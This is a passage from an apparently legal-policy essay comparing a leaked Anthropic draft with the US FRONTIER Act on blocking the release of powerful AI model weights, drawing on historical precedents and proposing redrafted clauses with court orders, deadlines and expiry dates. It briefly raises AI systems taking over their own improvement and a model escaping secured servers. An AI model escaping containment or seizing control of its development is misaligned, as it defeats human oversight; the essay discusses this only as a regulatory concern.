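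### The FRONTIER Act

The main competing bill is the U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced with four colleagues on 23 July. In September, the tracking site LegiScan listed it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. It lapses if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027.

The bill's threshold for harm is almost the same as in Anthropic's draft, but the order of events is reversed. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Lori Trahan's office (2026), the commerce secretary can suspend or restrict a model without first going to court. A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination and expires after 45 days. A final order needs a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk and expires after 90 days unless the secretary renews it with a new finding. The developer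 can demand a fast hearing within the government, where the secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to the federal courts in Washington.

| | Leaked Anthropic draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who blocks a model | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | The commerce secretary |
| When a judge becomes involved | Before the block | After the block, if the developer challenges it |
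| Meaning of "imminent" | The risk must be foreseeable and imminent | The risk must be present or impending |
| Who checks the developer | Evaluators who certify themselves | Organizations with a government licence |
| Stricter federal standards without a new Act | No | Yes, within limits, by regulation |

The FRONTIER Act's definition fits open publication better, because a risk can be present as soon as the weights are online, even if an attack is a year away. The bill would also let the government act on the day it learned of a danger.

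The weakness of these temporary orders is that they can expire before a court rules on them. The D.C. Circuit took 200 days to decide Anthropic's challenge to the supply-chain designation, while a 45-day order followed by a 90-day one lasts only 135. A secretary could keep a model off the market for more than four months on poor evidence, let the orders lapse and never have to defend them in court. The requirement to send each order to Congress makes this more visible but gives the developer no remedy.

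The sponsors considered starting with the courts. Their earlier draft would have let a state or federal attorney general ask a judge to block a model that an outside verifier found too dangerous, according to the Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*.

### Faster appeals, special courts and expiry dates

The US Congress tried to speed up judicial review of its 2002 campaign finance law by sending constitutional challenges to three judges in Washington, with a direct appeal to the Supreme Court, and ordering both courts to hurry. The three judges still took more than a year and wrote over 1,600 pages, and the Supreme Court ruled about twenty months after the law's adoption. A shorter route removes the wait between courts, but judges still need time to study the evidence. A case about one AI model should go faster than a case about a whole statute.

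Under the US Emergency Price Control Act of 1942, anyone who objected to a maximum price had to protest within 60 days and then go to a special court, the Emergency Court of Appeals, which could not suspend the price while the case ran. Albert Yakus, a Massachusetts meat dealer, sold beef above the maximum without having protested. He could not argue at his criminal trial that the price rule was invalid, and the Supreme Court upheld this restriction in 1944. The system kept prices under control during the war, but it meant that someone could go to prison under a rule that no court had tested.

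Special courts can also become too used to one side. In 1978 Congress created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court to approve surveillance of suspected foreign agents. For decades it heard only the government. Up to 2012 it refused about a dozen of some 34,000 requests, although its judges often made the government change a request first. Congress provided for independent lawyers to argue before the court only in 2015, after Edward Snowden revealed that it had allowed the mass collection of phone records. An AI court would face a similar problem if the state relied on tests that the developer could not see.

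An expiry date requires the legislature to look at a law again. The British powers to impose control orders expired every year unless both houses of Parliament renewed them, and they were renewed each time until a new government replaced the system in 2011. But under the Dutch Covid-19 Act, which let the government extend its emergency powers by only three months at a time, the powers lapsed after the Senate refused to approve another extension in May 2022.

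The danger is that clause A could lapse by accident. American price controls expired on 30 June 1946, after President Truman vetoed an extension he considered too weak. Congress restored them in late July, but prices had already jumped. If clause A lapsed in a similar way, the state could not recall weights that developers published before it was restored.

### Clause A with a court order

The example Act could use the court order from Anthropic's draft and the time limits from the FRONTIER Act. Clause A would then read as follows.

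- Anyone who intends to publish the weights of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations notifies the minister thirty days beforehand and encloses the results of safety tests.
- Within those thirty days, the minister may ask the court to forbid publication. The developer then waits for the court's provisional decision, which follows within fourteen days.
- The court forbids publication if the minister shows that the weights would substantially help someone to kill many people or disable essential services, and that no milder measure would prevent this. It weighs the harm of publication as well as the harm of a ban.
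- The court gives its final ruling within ninety days of the request, and an appeal takes at most sixty days more. A ban lapses after one year unless the minister proves the case again.

The court could be a chamber of three judges and two technical experts. The Enterprise Chamber of the Amsterdam court of appeal already uses a mixed bench for company disputes.

| Addition to clause A | Cost in speed | Gain in protection |
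|---|---|---|
| Notification instead of a licence | Every covered release waits thirty days, including harmless ones | If the minister does nothing, the developer may publish |
| Court order before a ban | The minister has only thirty days to collect evidence, and a contested release waits up to fourteen more | A judge hears the developer before any ban |
| Deadlines for the ruling and the appeal | Judges have less time to examine difficult evidence | A developer has a final answer within 180 days of notifying |
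| Expiry after one year | The state has to repeat its tests | A ban ends when the reasons for it do |

Developers would bear most of the delay, which is defensible because a late release is easier to repair than one that should not have happened. The state would bear the risk that the danger becomes clear only after the thirty days. If the developer has not yet published, an emergency power could let the minister forbid publication for seven days while asking the court for a longer ban.

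The criteria and deadlines would also remove the main objections to clause A under the European Convention, but not the conflict with the EU's AI Act.

### Clause B with exemptions and an expiry date

Requiring a judge's order before each application of clause B would make little sense, because the clause sets the same maximum for everyone. Here the developer, not the state, needs a way to reach a judge. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is an unlikely supporter of limits on AI development. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes legislation that would include speed limits to stop AI systems from fully taking over their own improvement.

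The redrafted clause would keep the maximum in the Act and add three rules. The minister would have to decide on a request for an exemption within six weeks, and grant it if the purpose of the run and the developer's precautions kept the danger low. A developer could appeal a refusal to the same special chamber, which would rule within eight weeks. The maximum would lapse after two years unless parliament renewed it after reading a report by independent scientists, with three months' grace if the vote came late.

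| Addition to clause B | Cost in speed | Gain in protection |
|---|---|---|
| Exemptions | Officials must assess each request, and an applicant waits up to six weeks | A hospital or university can show that its project is not dangerous |
| Appeal to the special chamber | Up to eight weeks more for the applicant | A judge can test the refusal for proportionality |
| Expiry after two years | Parliament must debate the maximum again, even in a busy year | An outdated maximum disappears unless parliament defends it |

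The exemption matters most under Dutch law, because it gives the minister a decision to make, and Article 120 does not protect that decision.

The chamber could also let a disputed training run start before its ruling if the developer agreed to keep the model on secured servers, use it only for safety tests and delete it if the chamber ruled against the developer. This would spare a research group months of waiting. It would be too risky for the very largest runs, which might produce a model that could escape from such servers, so the chamber would need the power to refuse.

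Parliament could go further and copy the wording of Article 7 into the Act, so that a court may not forbid publication because of the thoughts or feelings that a model's weights express. Article 120 would allow judges to apply this provision because it would be part of a statute, and they would finally have to decide whether weights express anything. The provision would cause no delay, but it could defeat a ban on a model that explains how to make a nerve agent if the court saw the explanation as protected content. Parliament could also remove developers' protection in a later Act by a simple majority.
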